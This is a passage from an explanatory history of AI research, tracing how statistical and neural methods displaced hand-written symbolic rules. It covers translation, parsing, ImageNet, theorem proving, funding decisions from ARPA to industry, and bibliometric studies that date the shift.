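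Further rounds bring the figures closer to the right answers. The full system, Candide, added probabilities for words that move, disappear or turn into several words, as "not" becomes *ne … pas*. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) reports that training on 2.2 million sentence pairs took 3,600 hours of processor time.

ARPA tested Candide against Systran, a commercial translation program that relied on dictionaries and hand-written rules. English speakers rated each translated sentence for fluency without seeing the original, then for adequacy, or how much of the meaning of a professional translation it preserved. They also answered multiple-choice questions about the content. All scores run from 0 to 1.

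| System | Fluency, 1992 | Fluency, 1993 | Adequacy, 1992 | Adequacy, 1993 | Comprehension, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 | 0.729 |
| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 | 0.813 |

Candide produced better English but lost more of the meaning, so the hand-written system scored higher on the measures that matter most in translation. *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) gives the comprehension scores and describes the test set of news stories and articles about company mergers, which was hard for a system that had learned French mostly from parliamentary debates. In January 1994 Candide scored lower on all three measures than XLT, another commercial program, according to *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994). For the adequacy test, the organisers cut the text into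 fragments of a length they hoped would suit rule-based and statistical systems equally.

Candide also combined statistics with linguistic analysis. Before translating, it reduced verbs to their infinitives and rearranged phrases such as "my aunt's pen" into the French order. It translated names and numbers by rule. The group added these steps because a program that learned *parle* and *parlent* separately wasted its data.

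Candide nevertheless influenced the field more than the 1993 ARPA scores, which favored the rule-based approach, would suggest. Green (2026), in *Xiaochang Li, Divination Engines*, a review of Li's history of language processing, explains why researchers found it much more controversial than the speech work. They could excuse ignoring linguistics in speech recognition, which looked like a problem of acoustics, but translation was about meaning, so they thought ignoring linguistics shouldn't work there at all. Candide's successors improved as text in many languages appeared online, and in 2007 Google replaced Systran with its own statistical system.

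### Parsing the Penn Treebank

Grammar should have been the hardest area for learned models to beat hand-written rules. Jelinek's group had expected a proper grammar to beat word counts, and wanted to learn one from a treebank, a large collection of sentences with their structures marked. In 1987 IBM paid the University of Lancaster to make one. IBM preferred intelligent native speakers to expert linguists because it wanted quantity and expected the mistakes to cancel out. Jelinek also lobbied DARPA for a larger American collection of language data. Mitch Marcus at the University of Pennsylvania led the Penn Treebank, which includes about a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*.

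The simplest way to use a treebank is to read the rules off the trees and count them. If 300 of 1,000 verb phrases consist of a verb followed by a noun phrase, the rule "VerbPhrase → Verb NounPhrase" gets a probability of 0.3. A tree's probability is the product of the probabilities of its rules, and the parser picks the most probable tree. The rules have the form Chomsky gave them in the 1950s, but a program collects them and calculates their probabilities.

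Eugene Charniak of Brown University showed in 1996 that even this crude method got roughly 80% of the phrases right. He had started in symbolic AI with a 1972 MIT thesis on understanding children's stories. In Brown's *Charniak gets lifetime award* (2011), he said he and many others had taken a "false track" in thinking the mathematics behind language processing was logic.

IBM's SPATTER parser, which David Magerman described in 1995, competed more directly with written rules. On sentences from computer manuals, it clearly beat the grammar that IBM's own experts had written for them. It scored about 86% on *Wall Street Journal* sentences of up to 40 words. By 2000 Charniak had a parser that scored about 90%, and neural networks later passed 95%.

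The usual score, PARSEVAL, compares the phrases in the parser's tree with those in the treebank's. If the treebank attaches "with the telescope" to "saw" in "I saw the man with the telescope", its tree has six phrases: the whole sentence, "I", "saw the man with the telescope", "the man", "with the telescope" and "the telescope". A parser that attaches "with the telescope" to "the man" instead finds all six and adds a seventh, "the man with the telescope". It scores 100% for the share of the treebank's phrases it found and 86% for the share of its own phrases that are correct, although its tree gives the sentence the wrong meaning.

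The treebank also contained a lot of linguistic knowledge. People had decided what counts as a noun phrase and where phrases attach, and had marked tens of thousands of sentences accordingly. Knowledge that people used to write into the program was now in its training data. This made it easier to collect, because someone who can't state a rule for attaching "with the telescope" can usually say where it belongs in a particular sentence.

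### ImageNet 2012

The ImageNet contest gave entrants about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, including container ships and dozens of dog breeds, and asked them to label 100,000 new ones. A system could make five guesses for each picture and made an error if none was right. The best system had an error rate of 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the neural network now called AlexNet, which had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team.

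The runner-up measured properties that researchers had designed, such as the directions in which brightness changes around a point, and used a statistical method to learn which combinations of these measurements went with which label. AlexNet learned the measurements as well. Its first layer, which looks at small areas of the image, learned to detect edges and patches of colour, and later layers combined these into larger patterns. The contest was therefore between two kinds of learned system, as symbolic programs with hand-written rules for recognising a dog had fallen out of serious competition long before.

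Koch and Peterson stress that AlexNet's design was old. Yann LeCun's network of 1989 had almost the same architecture but only about 10,000 adjustable weights, while AlexNet had 60 million. The labelled photographs and the graphics chips that Krizhevsky used to train AlexNet in under a week made the larger network possible. The result persuaded many researchers that a bigger network with more data would do better, and for image recognition it did. By 2015 the best network had an error rate of 3.6%, compared with 5.1% for a person who had practised the task.

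### The "bitter lesson"

Richard Sutton, known for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, argued from this history in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers gain only for a while by building their knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying, but after some years the gains level off and the built-in knowledge begins to get in the way. Meanwhile computing becomes far cheaper, and general methods that can use any amount of it overtake the specialised ones. He named two such methods, search and learning, and took his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

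Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" argues that building human knowledge into programs by hand was the losing approach. The essay is often read as declaring victory for neural networks, but one of its main examples is Deep Blue's win at chess. Deep Blue relied on search, which was central to symbolic AI from the beginning.

Sutton also simplified the history. He described a 1970s DARPA speech competition in which statistical methods using hidden Markov models beat methods that used human knowledge. Harpy, which had a hand-written grammar, won in 1976, and Markov models did not win clearly until 1988. Sutton's version is partly defensible, since Huang and colleagues class Harpy with Dragon as a Markov-type system, and Harpy did win by searching more. But Candide was still behind in 1993, so anyone applying the lesson at the time would have had to trust it for years without evidence from the scores.

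Rodney Brooks replied within days in an essay called "A Better Lesson", arguing that people still supply a lot of the knowledge. AlexNet, for example, applies the same detectors everywhere in a picture because its designers knew that a dog in the corner looks like a dog in the middle. The physicist and machine-learning researcher Max Welling added that learning from scratch works when there is plenty of data, as in Go, where a program can generate more by playing itself. In medicine, or for rare events on the road, there may never be enough, and a model of how the world works can make up for the missing data. Both objections limit the lesson without reversing it. The knowledge in Brooks's example is much more general than a rule about dogs, and later vision networks have done well with less of it built in.

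Another objection is that nearly all of these benchmarks scored accuracy alone. MYCIN could show a physician the rule behind its question, and a programmer could correct it by editing one line, but measures such as word error rate don't capture these advantages. Koch and Peterson report that machine-learning papers once commonly included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so show which methods need little data. Tables of final accuracy largely replaced them. Koch and Peterson add that once publication depends on a record score, the safest career move is to improve the current winner slightly.

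In Green's review, Li goes further. She thinks statistical language processing had an advantage because it produced "the type of systems that could be tested most effectively", and that researchers then risked confusing the score with progress. The telescope example and Candide's good English both support the second point. Her first point explains the results less convincingly, because DARPA's method was just as easy to apply to Carnegie Mellon's rules, which produced transcripts and nearly won in 1987. The scoring determined which qualities counted. That seems fair for a dictation program, whose users want the right words and rarely ask why they got them, but less fair for medical advice, where a physician has to decide whether to believe the answer.

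### Learned models that propose and symbolic tools that check

Some of the strongest systems since 2024 combine the two approaches. A neurosymbolic system joins a learned model to an explicit symbolic component, such as a proof checker. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2024, proves theorems in geometry. Suppose a triangle has sides AB and AC of equal length, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal:

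1. A symbolic engine applies its geometric rules to the diagram until nothing new follows. Here it gets stuck, because there are no two triangles to compare.
2. A language model suggests adding something to the diagram, in this case D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine tries again. AB equals AC, BD equals DC, and AD belongs to both of the smaller triangles, so these match exactly, and the angles at B and C are equal.

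The symbolic engine can't easily suggest new points and lines itself, because there is no limit to how many one could add. The learned model deals with this combinatorial explosion, as in earlier cases, by guessing well. It was trained on 100 million examples that the symbolic engine produced by working out the consequences of random diagrams, so nobody had to collect human proofs.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, within the time limits. The best earlier program had solved 10, and the average gold medallist would have solved about 26. Later in 2024, Shiven Sinha and colleagues found that Wu's method, an older symbolic technique, solved 15 of the problems on an ordinary laptop, and that adding it to AlphaGeometry raised the total to 27. In 2025 another group reported that HAGeo, a program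 with no neural network, solved 28, three more than AlphaGeometry alone. HAGeo uses hand-written heuristics to choose which extra points to add to a diagram.

DeepMind's AlphaProof works in most other areas of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose central program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. The kernel is small enough for people to inspect. AlphaProof trained by attempting millions of problems, and each proof that Lean accepted reinforced the choices that had led to it. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a new version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth, for a total of 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean by hand.

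By 2026 models were settling questions that had been open for decades, with Lean checking the proofs. Lean can't check whether the formal statement of a theorem means what mathematicians intended, so people still have to read the statement. But it is usually short, while the proof may run to thousands of lines.

The Logic Theorist searched for proofs and checked that each step followed the rules. Learned models now do most of the searching, while symbolic programs still do the checking. People disagree about whether this vindicates symbolic AI.

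Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s for systems that combine written rules with learned models. His 2025 essay "How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI" points to two leading language models of the time, which did much better on some tests when they could write and run ordinary computer code. Geoffrey Hinton has been scornful of such combinations. According to Marcus, Hinton told European leaders that further investment in symbol manipulation would be a huge mistake, like investing in combustion engines in the age of electric cars.

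The best evidence against Marcus comes from the same Olympiad. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores by writing proofs in ordinary English, without Lean or a geometry engine. Finding the proofs therefore did not require a symbolic checker, though human judges had to mark them. Newell and Simon had argued that intelligence lies in knowing enough to avoid searching, and these systems store that knowledge in learned weights.

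Marcus is right about the methods. Lean's logic is hand-written, and so is most of Mathlib, its library of more than 200,000 theorems, which volunteers began in 2017. Mathlib is the kind of large, consistent body of formal knowledge that Lenat wanted for Cyc, and it succeeded in a subject where every term has an exact definition. Its success doesn't support GOFAI, the theory that people think by manipulating symbols, since nobody proposes that mathematicians think the way Lean works.

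## Money, sponsors and the AI winter

DARPA funded the speech contests that Markov models won in 1987 and 1988, and it had also funded much of the symbolic research of the previous twenty-five years. Symbolic AI may have declined because its sponsors turned against it, but funding records can only partly test this explanation. Their dates and amounts can rule out a cause that came after its supposed effect. However, the records rarely include reasons, so they usually can't show whether a sponsor dropped a method because it had failed or the method failed because the sponsor had dropped it.

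### Funding people

The first AI researchers got small sums from several sources. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth summer, the Air Force paid for the Logic Theorist through the RAND Corporation, and the Navy paid for Rosenblatt's perceptrons. IBM had sent people to Dartmouth, but its interest declined around 1960, when an internal report strongly opposed broad support for AI, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

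In 1962 ARPA opened an office for computing research under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted computers and people to work as close partners. His motto was "Fund people, not projects!" In 1963 he gave MIT $2.2 million (more than $20 million in 2023 dollars) for Project MAC. Koch and Peterson write that much of the money went to Minsky. According to the National Research Council, however, the project was mainly meant to let many people share one computer, and it spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, or roughly $770,000. Roland and Shiman report in *Strategic Computing* (2002) that Licklider helped his former MIT colleague Robert Fano develop the proposal and then apparently reviewed it alone. Licklider later returned to MIT and directed the project.

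In *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (Aspray, 1989), Feigenbaum described how ARPA funded his work. Licklider had sought him out when he was a little-known assistant professor at Berkeley, probably because Newell and Simon had recommended him. His proposals to ARPA were "little more than a handshake", and he could change the topic halfway through the year. A typical grant from the National Science Foundation was then $25,000 to $35,000, too little to build a large program. When DENDRAL began to work well, Licklider told him to double his budget, and it later doubled again, to about $800,000. The National Institutes of Health gave his group even more over the years, but it relied on outside reviewers, and each renewal took him half a year of work.

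Feigenbaum thought ARPA was looking for excellence, though he admitted that outsiders saw an "in" group of people who had studied with Newell, Simon, Minsky or Fano. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford, which explains why a few laboratories set the field's direction. This spending pattern is weaker evidence that ARPA preferred symbolic AI to neural networks, because Licklider's office also supported work on pattern recognition. But ARPA's funding of known people did little for researchers outside their circle, and by the mid-1960s few people inside it worked on neural networks.

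### ALPAC and Pierce's letter

American sponsors gave up on machine translation before any other part of the field. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a panel of scientists chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, to find out what their money had achieved. ALPAC reported in 1966 that computer translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that there was no shortage of human translators. It recommended better tools for translators and support for computational linguistics as a science, without expecting useful translations soon. Sponsors acted mostly on the criticism and cut off most American funding for machine translation, though a few projects survived. In 1970 the Air Force began using Systran, the rule-based program that later competed with Candide, to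 translate Russian.

Three years after ALPAC, Pierce attacked speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He argued that a machine could not recognise ordinary speech without something like a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, and that researchers were attracting money with glamour and deceit. He wanted work from which "simple, clear, sure knowledge is gained". Bell Labs stopped its work on speech recognition and did not resume it until after he had left.

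Koch and Peterson say that Pierce's criticism largely ended interest in funding computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986, apart from one last attempt with symbolic methods. For that attempt, Lawrence Roberts, by then head of ARPA's computing office, committed $3 million a year for five years in 1971 to the speech project that produced Harpy and Hearsay-II. He acted against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, and he originally wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words. So Pierce's letter stopped work at one laboratory, but ARPA and IBM, two of the richest sponsors in computing, ignored it.

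The end of ARPA's speech project is harder to explain as a reaction to results. Harpy had met the targets, and Roberts had planned another five years of work, but DARPA refused to pay for it. According to the National Research Council, nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start, so some DARPA managers believed that the programme had failed. When DARPA returned to speech in the 1980s, its managers agreed on the tests with researchers in advance.

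### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council helped fund Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in the 1960s. By the early 1970s, the department's members were quarrelling over administration and access to computers. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) says the council was worried that British AI wasn't delivering what researchers had promised. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, says the council wanted grounds for withdrawing its money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh.

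The council chose James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician with no experience of AI. In the *Lighthill Report* (1972), he described his survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading. He divided the field into three parts: automation for industry, the use of computers to study the brain, and a "bridge" between them, mainly the building of general-purpose robots. He supported the first two but opposed the bridge, because he thought industrial automation and brain research had little in common beyond their use of computers.

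The council published the survey in 1973 with comments from other scientists, including Michie. The *Lighthill Report* of Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) contains both the attack and some of the defence, but far more people knew it by reputation than had read it. Edinburgh's robot project lost its funding, and AI research continued at only a few British universities, though Britain's AI society became an independent body in 1974, according to Alonso.

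According to the National Research Council, the report also led the US Defense Department to set up a panel, which included leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had built the robot Shakey.

### Was there a first AI winter?

American policy had begun to change before Lighthill wrote his report. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct military use. (Haigh dates this to 1973, perhaps because he groups it with later changes.) Congress repealed it within a year or so, but Roland and Shiman say defence officials kept the habits they had formed under it.

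The pressure grew when George Heilmeier became director of DARPA in 1975. He asked what was new about each proposal, how to measure its success and what its milestones were. AI researchers told him to "get the money to the good people and don't ask any questions", and he refused. The agency had spent more than $50 million on AI, and many defence officials couldn't name anything they had gained from it. That spring Licklider, back for a second term, warned the laboratory heads that the AI budget would stay the same but have to cover military applications as well as research.

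The amount of funding changed less than the conditions attached to it. Roland and Shiman report that the share of the computing office's money going to basic research fell from about 60% in the early 1970s to about 40% later in the decade. Heilmeier held the total level while prices rose by 6% or more a year, so its real value fell. Feigenbaum told Aspray that defending AI was "rough" in those years, but he could not remember any budget cuts, or at most small ones. He said the researchers knew almost nothing about military needs, so DARPA's staff wrote the military justifications and attached them to the proposals.

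Historians usually call this period the first AI winter, but they date it differently, probably because they disagree about what happened. Work (2016) writes in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* that government funding was drying up by the late 1960s. Koch and Peterson date the winter to 1971–74 and add that DARPA protected the leading laboratories. For a long time, Wikipedia's dates were 1974–80.

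Haigh denies that the winter happened at all. He counted members of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice the 1969 figure, and 3,500 by mid-1978. ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so by then one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. The main international AI conference had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977. Haigh suspects that the story of a winter comes from people at the few highly visible laboratories, because they wrote the memoirs.

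Membership figures can't show that grants held up, because they measure interest and joining a society costs very little. But a similar measure, combined attendance at AI conferences, did decline in the later winter. Communications of the ACM reports that it fell sharply from its 1986 peak and kept falling until about 1999. If the 1970s had been anything like that, the membership figures should show it. The cuts to machine translation, to Edinburgh and to American robotics happened in different years for different reasons, and none stopped the field as a whole from growing.

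### The Sloan Foundation and cognitive science

In 1977, while DARPA was asking for military applications, the private Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began a programme in cognitive science, having just finished one in neuroscience. It planned to spend up to $15 million and eventually spent about $20 million. In 1978 its advisers drew the field as a hexagon, with psychology, linguistics, computer science, philosophy, neuroscience and anthropology at the corners and lines joining the pairs that already worked together. The foundation gave grants for research, visitors and training to universities including MIT, Berkeley and San Diego.

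This money helped give the psychological side of symbolic AI a home outside computer science. It also helped pay for the programme at San Diego that brought Hinton there and hosted the 1979 conference where the revival of neural networks began. The foundation paid people from different disciplines to work together, without setting out to support connectionism, and some of them concluded that the symbolic approach was wrong. Communications of the ACM notes that computer science had by then largely excluded neural networks from AI, which left room for cognitive science to take them up.

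### Japan, Strategic Computing and the boom

In 1982 the Japanese government started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would directly run logical rules such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent." The computers would apply these rules on many processors at once, and the planners hoped this would make them fast enough to hold conversations in ordinary language. The project cost about 54 billion yen, or some $400 million.

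Feigenbaum led a campaign to present the project as a threat to American industry, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Governments responded quickly. Britain started the £350 million Alvey programme, which included expert systems, ten years after the Lighthill report. Europe launched the joint research programme ESPRIT. American companies had already formed MCC, the consortium that hosted Cyc.

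DARPA announced the Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to restore the research funding that Heilmeier had cut. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, sold the plan to Congress by linking it to Japan and to President Reagan's military build-up. DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage air battles. All three depended on chips, computer design and AI software all advancing at the same time.

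The National Research Council gives figures for federal spending on AI research, from which one can work out how much came from Strategic Computing. All are in millions of dollars:

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal AI research | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Strategic Computing's share of this | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
| DARPA's basic AI research | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 |

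About 60% of the programme's money went to industry, mostly to established defence contractors. Private investors also put in money. Because of XCON, many companies believed that expert systems could save millions, and start-ups sold them software, advice and Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed for the Lisp language. Feigenbaum helped found three companies.

Some researchers expected trouble. At the American AI society's 1984 meeting, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which Strategic Computing collapsed, Japan gave up, every start-up failed and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

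### The collapse after 1987

The market for Lisp machines failed in 1987, mainly because ordinary workstations from companies like Sun had become fast enough and cost much less. Demand for expert-system software fell soon afterwards, partly because few companies could afford to maintain their systems' rules as DEC did. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle, and by the early 1990s it had gradually replaced Strategic Computing with a new programme for high-performance computing.

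Federal cuts may have deepened the AI winter but did not start it, because the market had already begun to fail by then. The table shows that total federal spending rose in 1988, as did Strategic Computing's part, although Wikipedia's *AI winter*, in a version from 2014, lists the program's cancellation of new AI spending that year among the causes. DARPA's spending on basic research did fall, from $44 million to $36 million, and its budget for information sciences, which included basic AI research, dropped from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

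The products also survived. The National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate of more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems in use and a North American market worth about $250 million a year. Programmers kept writing if-then rules for business software, and in the 1990s they called them "business logic". What failed was the idea that a company could buy a general tool and capture its experts' knowledge with it. Statistical learning had little to do with this failure, since hardly anyone in 1987 was choosing between an expert system and a learned model.

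### Did sponsors choose statistics?

The best evidence that they did comes from DARPA's speech programme. In 1985, before statistical systems had won any of its contests, DARPA decided to judge systems by a single score on shared data. Koch and Peterson see this as the turning point, because it replaced the field's own judgement of good work with the sponsor's. The National Research Council says the yearly tests quickly spread the winning techniques to every participant and may have narrowed the range of approaches people tried.

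DARPA even supported IBM's translation system Candide in the early 1990s, when Systran still scored higher on preserving meaning. It also supported rival projects that used linguistic knowledge, so it was backing several methods at once, but a sponsor that simply followed results might not have paid for Candide at all.

However, DARPA's managers chose how systems would be scored and left the method open, letting systems with hand-written rules compete in the first contest. IBM had also developed statistical speech recognition with its own money. ARPA had supported the approach early on, more or less by accident, when it funded the Bakers' Dragon system. The couple later founded Dragon Systems, which won DARPA contracts from 1986 and released a successful dictation program in 1997.

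The size of the budgets is also evidence that sponsors did not decide the outcome. Strategic Computing gave expert systems and machine vision far more money than Jelinek's group at IBM ever had, yet Roland and Shiman conclude that the program never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. DARPA was able to get researchers to compete on accuracy, and its sponsorship probably hastened the spread of statistical methods, but it could not make hand-written rules win. In speech, at least, its managers backed the methods with the better results once they had those results.

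### Companies take over

The neural networks that won in 2012 had cost very little, and in their case the large sums came after the result. Hinton had left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto in the 1980s, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on Reagan's missile-defence plan. From 2004 a Canadian research institute gave him and a small group of colleagues modest support when few others were interested. AlexNet needed only two graphics cards made for video games. Within months of its victory, Google had paid $44 million for a company made up of Hinton and his two students. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind for between $400 million and $600 million, according to Work, and Facebook, Twitter and Intel also bought AI companies.

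Haigh, in *Artificial Intelligence*, the slides for a talk on the history of the name, contrasts twentieth-century AI, which governments funded, with today's, which investors fund. That is a little too neat, since investors also fed the boom of the 1980s, but the recent change is much larger:

- Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had gone from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.
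- Stanford's AI Index found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024.
- Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, up from 40% in 2019.

American government agencies outside defence set aside $1.5 billion for AI in 2021, about as much as Google's parent company spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

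From this point on it is hard to separate money from results, because a larger budget buys a larger network, which usually scores better. Koch and Peterson argue that the big companies have the resources to explore other approaches but less reason to do so. A university group with a new idea can no longer easily show that the idea would beat the leading models at the same scale.

Symbolic AI would not necessarily have done as well with the same money. A company can double the computing power behind a neural network by buying more chips. To double a set of hand-written rules, it has to hire more people, who must agree with each other and keep the new rules consistent with the old ones, as Lenat had to do with Cyc.

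## Counts of papers and citations

Historians and sociologists count papers and citations, a method called bibliometrics, to find out what researchers worked on. These counts can date a change more reliably than people's memories can, and they can show whether AI researchers kept reading psychologists and linguists. They rarely show why anyone changed their mind, and the results depend heavily on which papers someone decides to count.

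### Symbolic AI against neural networks

Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, made the most direct comparison. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a large database of scholarly publications, for two lists of terms:

- The symbolic list included "expert system", "knowledge representation", "theorem prover", "tree search", "Lisp" and "Prolog". It found 65,522 publications.
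- The connectionist list included "artificial neural network", "perceptron", "Boltzmann machine" and "deep learning". It found 106,278.

They then compared how many works each group cited, adjusting for the total number of publications in the database. Their graph covers 1935 to 2005. Connectionist works lead at first, symbolic works lead from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist works clearly lead again from the mid-1990s.

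The graph starts before most of the search terms existed, so its dates must be those of the cited works. A 2017 paper on deep learning that cites McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 article and the 1986 backpropagation paper would add one to the connectionist total for each of those earlier years. The graph therefore partly measures what later researchers found useful, and by 2018 far more of them worked on neural networks than on expert systems. It doesn't show that most AI researchers had switched to connectionism by 1995. Cardon and colleagues write that connectionism came back "under the banner of deep learning", but hardly anyone used that name before 2006.

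The search terms also pick up papers that have little to do with the dispute over AI. A paper about storing database records in a search tree counts as symbolic, and one that predicts floods with an artificial neural network counts as connectionist. Neither list includes hidden Markov models, Bayesian networks or support vector machines, so both counts mostly miss the statistical methods that beat rules in speech recognition and parsing. Web of Science holds few abstracts from before 1991, which makes older papers harder to find, and it covers journals better than conferences, where much AI research appears. The broad order of events is probably right, but the mid-1990s date could easily be several years out.

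Cardon and colleagues also mapped the 100 authors cited most often in 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence". They linked two authors if the same publications regularly cited both, and a program then divided the map into two groups. One group included Hinton, Rumelhart and LeCun, along with statisticians such as Leo Breiman and Vladimir Vapnik. The other included McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon, along with their critics Dreyfus, Searle and Brooks. People who write about symbolic AI tend to cite its critics too, so frequent citation doesn't necessarily mean agreement.

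### The statistical turn in language processing

Computational linguists have an unusually good record of their field in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of their papers. In 2008 David Hall, Daniel Jurafsky and Christopher Manning of Stanford applied a topic model to the papers from 1978 to 2006, in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*. A topic model is a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same papers, such as "parser", "grammar" and "derivation", and estimates how much of each paper comes from each group. A topic's share for a year is the average of its shares in that year's papers. If a year had only two papers, with 30% and 10% of their words from the probability topic, that topic's share would be 20%.

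The probability topic began to rise in 1988. Research on meaning and understanding, the kind of work Schank did, fell sharply between 1978 and 2001. If that fall was steady, it began ten years before statistical methods took off, so they can't have started it. Hall and colleagues chose the topics partly by hand, discarding those they thought irrelevant and picking starting words for some the program had missed.

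Ashton Anderson, Jurafsky and Dan McFarland used the same archive in 2012 to follow authors as they moved between topics. They divided the years from 1980 to 2008 into four periods:

- From 1980 to 1988 the field worked on its early, mostly rule-based topics.
- From 1989 to 1994 the US government ran contests in which programs extracted facts from messages or answered spoken questions about flights.
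- Until 2001 the field was in transition.
- From 2002 researchers shared a common set of mostly probabilistic methods.

They found that the government contests brought new people into the field and linked the early topics to the later probabilistic ones. This fits the view that DARPA hastened the change. It also suggests that the field changed partly because newcomers arrived, so the change did not require persuading everyone who had written rules in 1985.

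Kenneth Church, who had worked on statistical methods at Bell Labs, used a simpler count in his 2011 essay *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*. Robert Moore and Frederick Jelinek had separately surveyed papers from the field's main annual meeting and judged which were statistical. The share rose from almost none in the mid-1980s to nearly all by the mid-2000s. The "statistical" label is broad and includes parsers trained on hand-annotated treebanks. But the two surveys produced much the same curve, and the rise began at the same time as in the topic model.

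Church thought the field swung between rules and data about every twenty years, as each generation rebelled against its teachers. He suggested that rules might return in the 2010s and worried that students no longer learned enough linguistics to be ready. Neural networks took over instead.

### Deep learning against other learned models

Koch and Peterson counted papers to find out when neural networks displaced their rivals within machine learning. They took 90,000 papers, published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading conferences, from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scholarly papers. They searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords belonging to five approaches. They used a statistical program to estimate how often new papers on each approach appeared and to detect lasting changes in that rate. For example, a change from 20 papers one month to 23 the next and back to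 20 would count as chance, while a lasting rise from 20 to 60 would count as a shift.

The number of papers on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, the year after AlexNet's victory. The number on other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Before that, decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular in the early 1990s, support vector machines from the middle of that decade, and more flexible Bayesian models in the 2000s. Neural networks competed with these methods, but by the early 2000s they were out of favour because they were hard to train.

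All five approaches were kinds of machine learning, so the study can't show when symbolic AI declined, and it begins after that decline was well under way. Its list of conferences leaves out the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, where a lot of symbolic work appeared. It also omits the International Conference on Learning Representations, which LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded in 2013 for deep learning, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025). Adding that conference would make the jump larger, so the result for deep learning is fairly reliable.

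The exact year of the jump is less certain. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate AI, describes Koch and Peterson's result as a boom "around the year of 2014". The change came later outside computer science. *From inference to prediction* (2026) compared the growth of individual methods with the growth of each discipline as a whole. If papers using a method increase by 5% a year while the discipline grows by 8%, the method is losing ground even though more people use it every year. Since 2015, deep learning and AI have grown faster than total output in all four of the broad domains the study covers. Linear and logistic regression, which scientists have traditionally used to work out which factors matter, have stagnated or fallen behind in health, the life sciences and the social sciences, though logistic regression is still firmly established in medicine.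 In most of science, then, deep learning has gained on older statistical methods rather than on hand-written rules, which were never a major competitor there.

### Why the dates differ

Counts of papers and citations date the shift away from symbolic AI to 1988, the mid-1990s or 2013. All three dates can be right, partly because neural networks can overtake symbolic AI in one year and start growing much faster in another. Suppose researchers publish 120 symbolic papers every year, while papers on neural networks go from 50 to 100, 150, 200 and then 800. Neural networks overtake in the third year, but the jump comes in the fifth. Cardon and colleagues looked for a crossover like the one in the third year, and Koch and Peterson looked for a jump like the one in the fifth.

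The studies also compare different things. In language processing, probabilistic methods replaced hand-written rules, and neural networks played little part until the 2010s. Cardon and colleagues compared symbolic methods with neural networks across AI and left out most of the statistical methods in between. Koch and Peterson compared neural networks with those statistical methods and left out symbolic AI. A researcher who moved from Prolog to hidden Markov models in 1990 and then to neural networks in 2012 would appear in the language-processing count in 1990 and in Koch and Peterson's in 2012, but might not appear in Cardon and colleagues' count.

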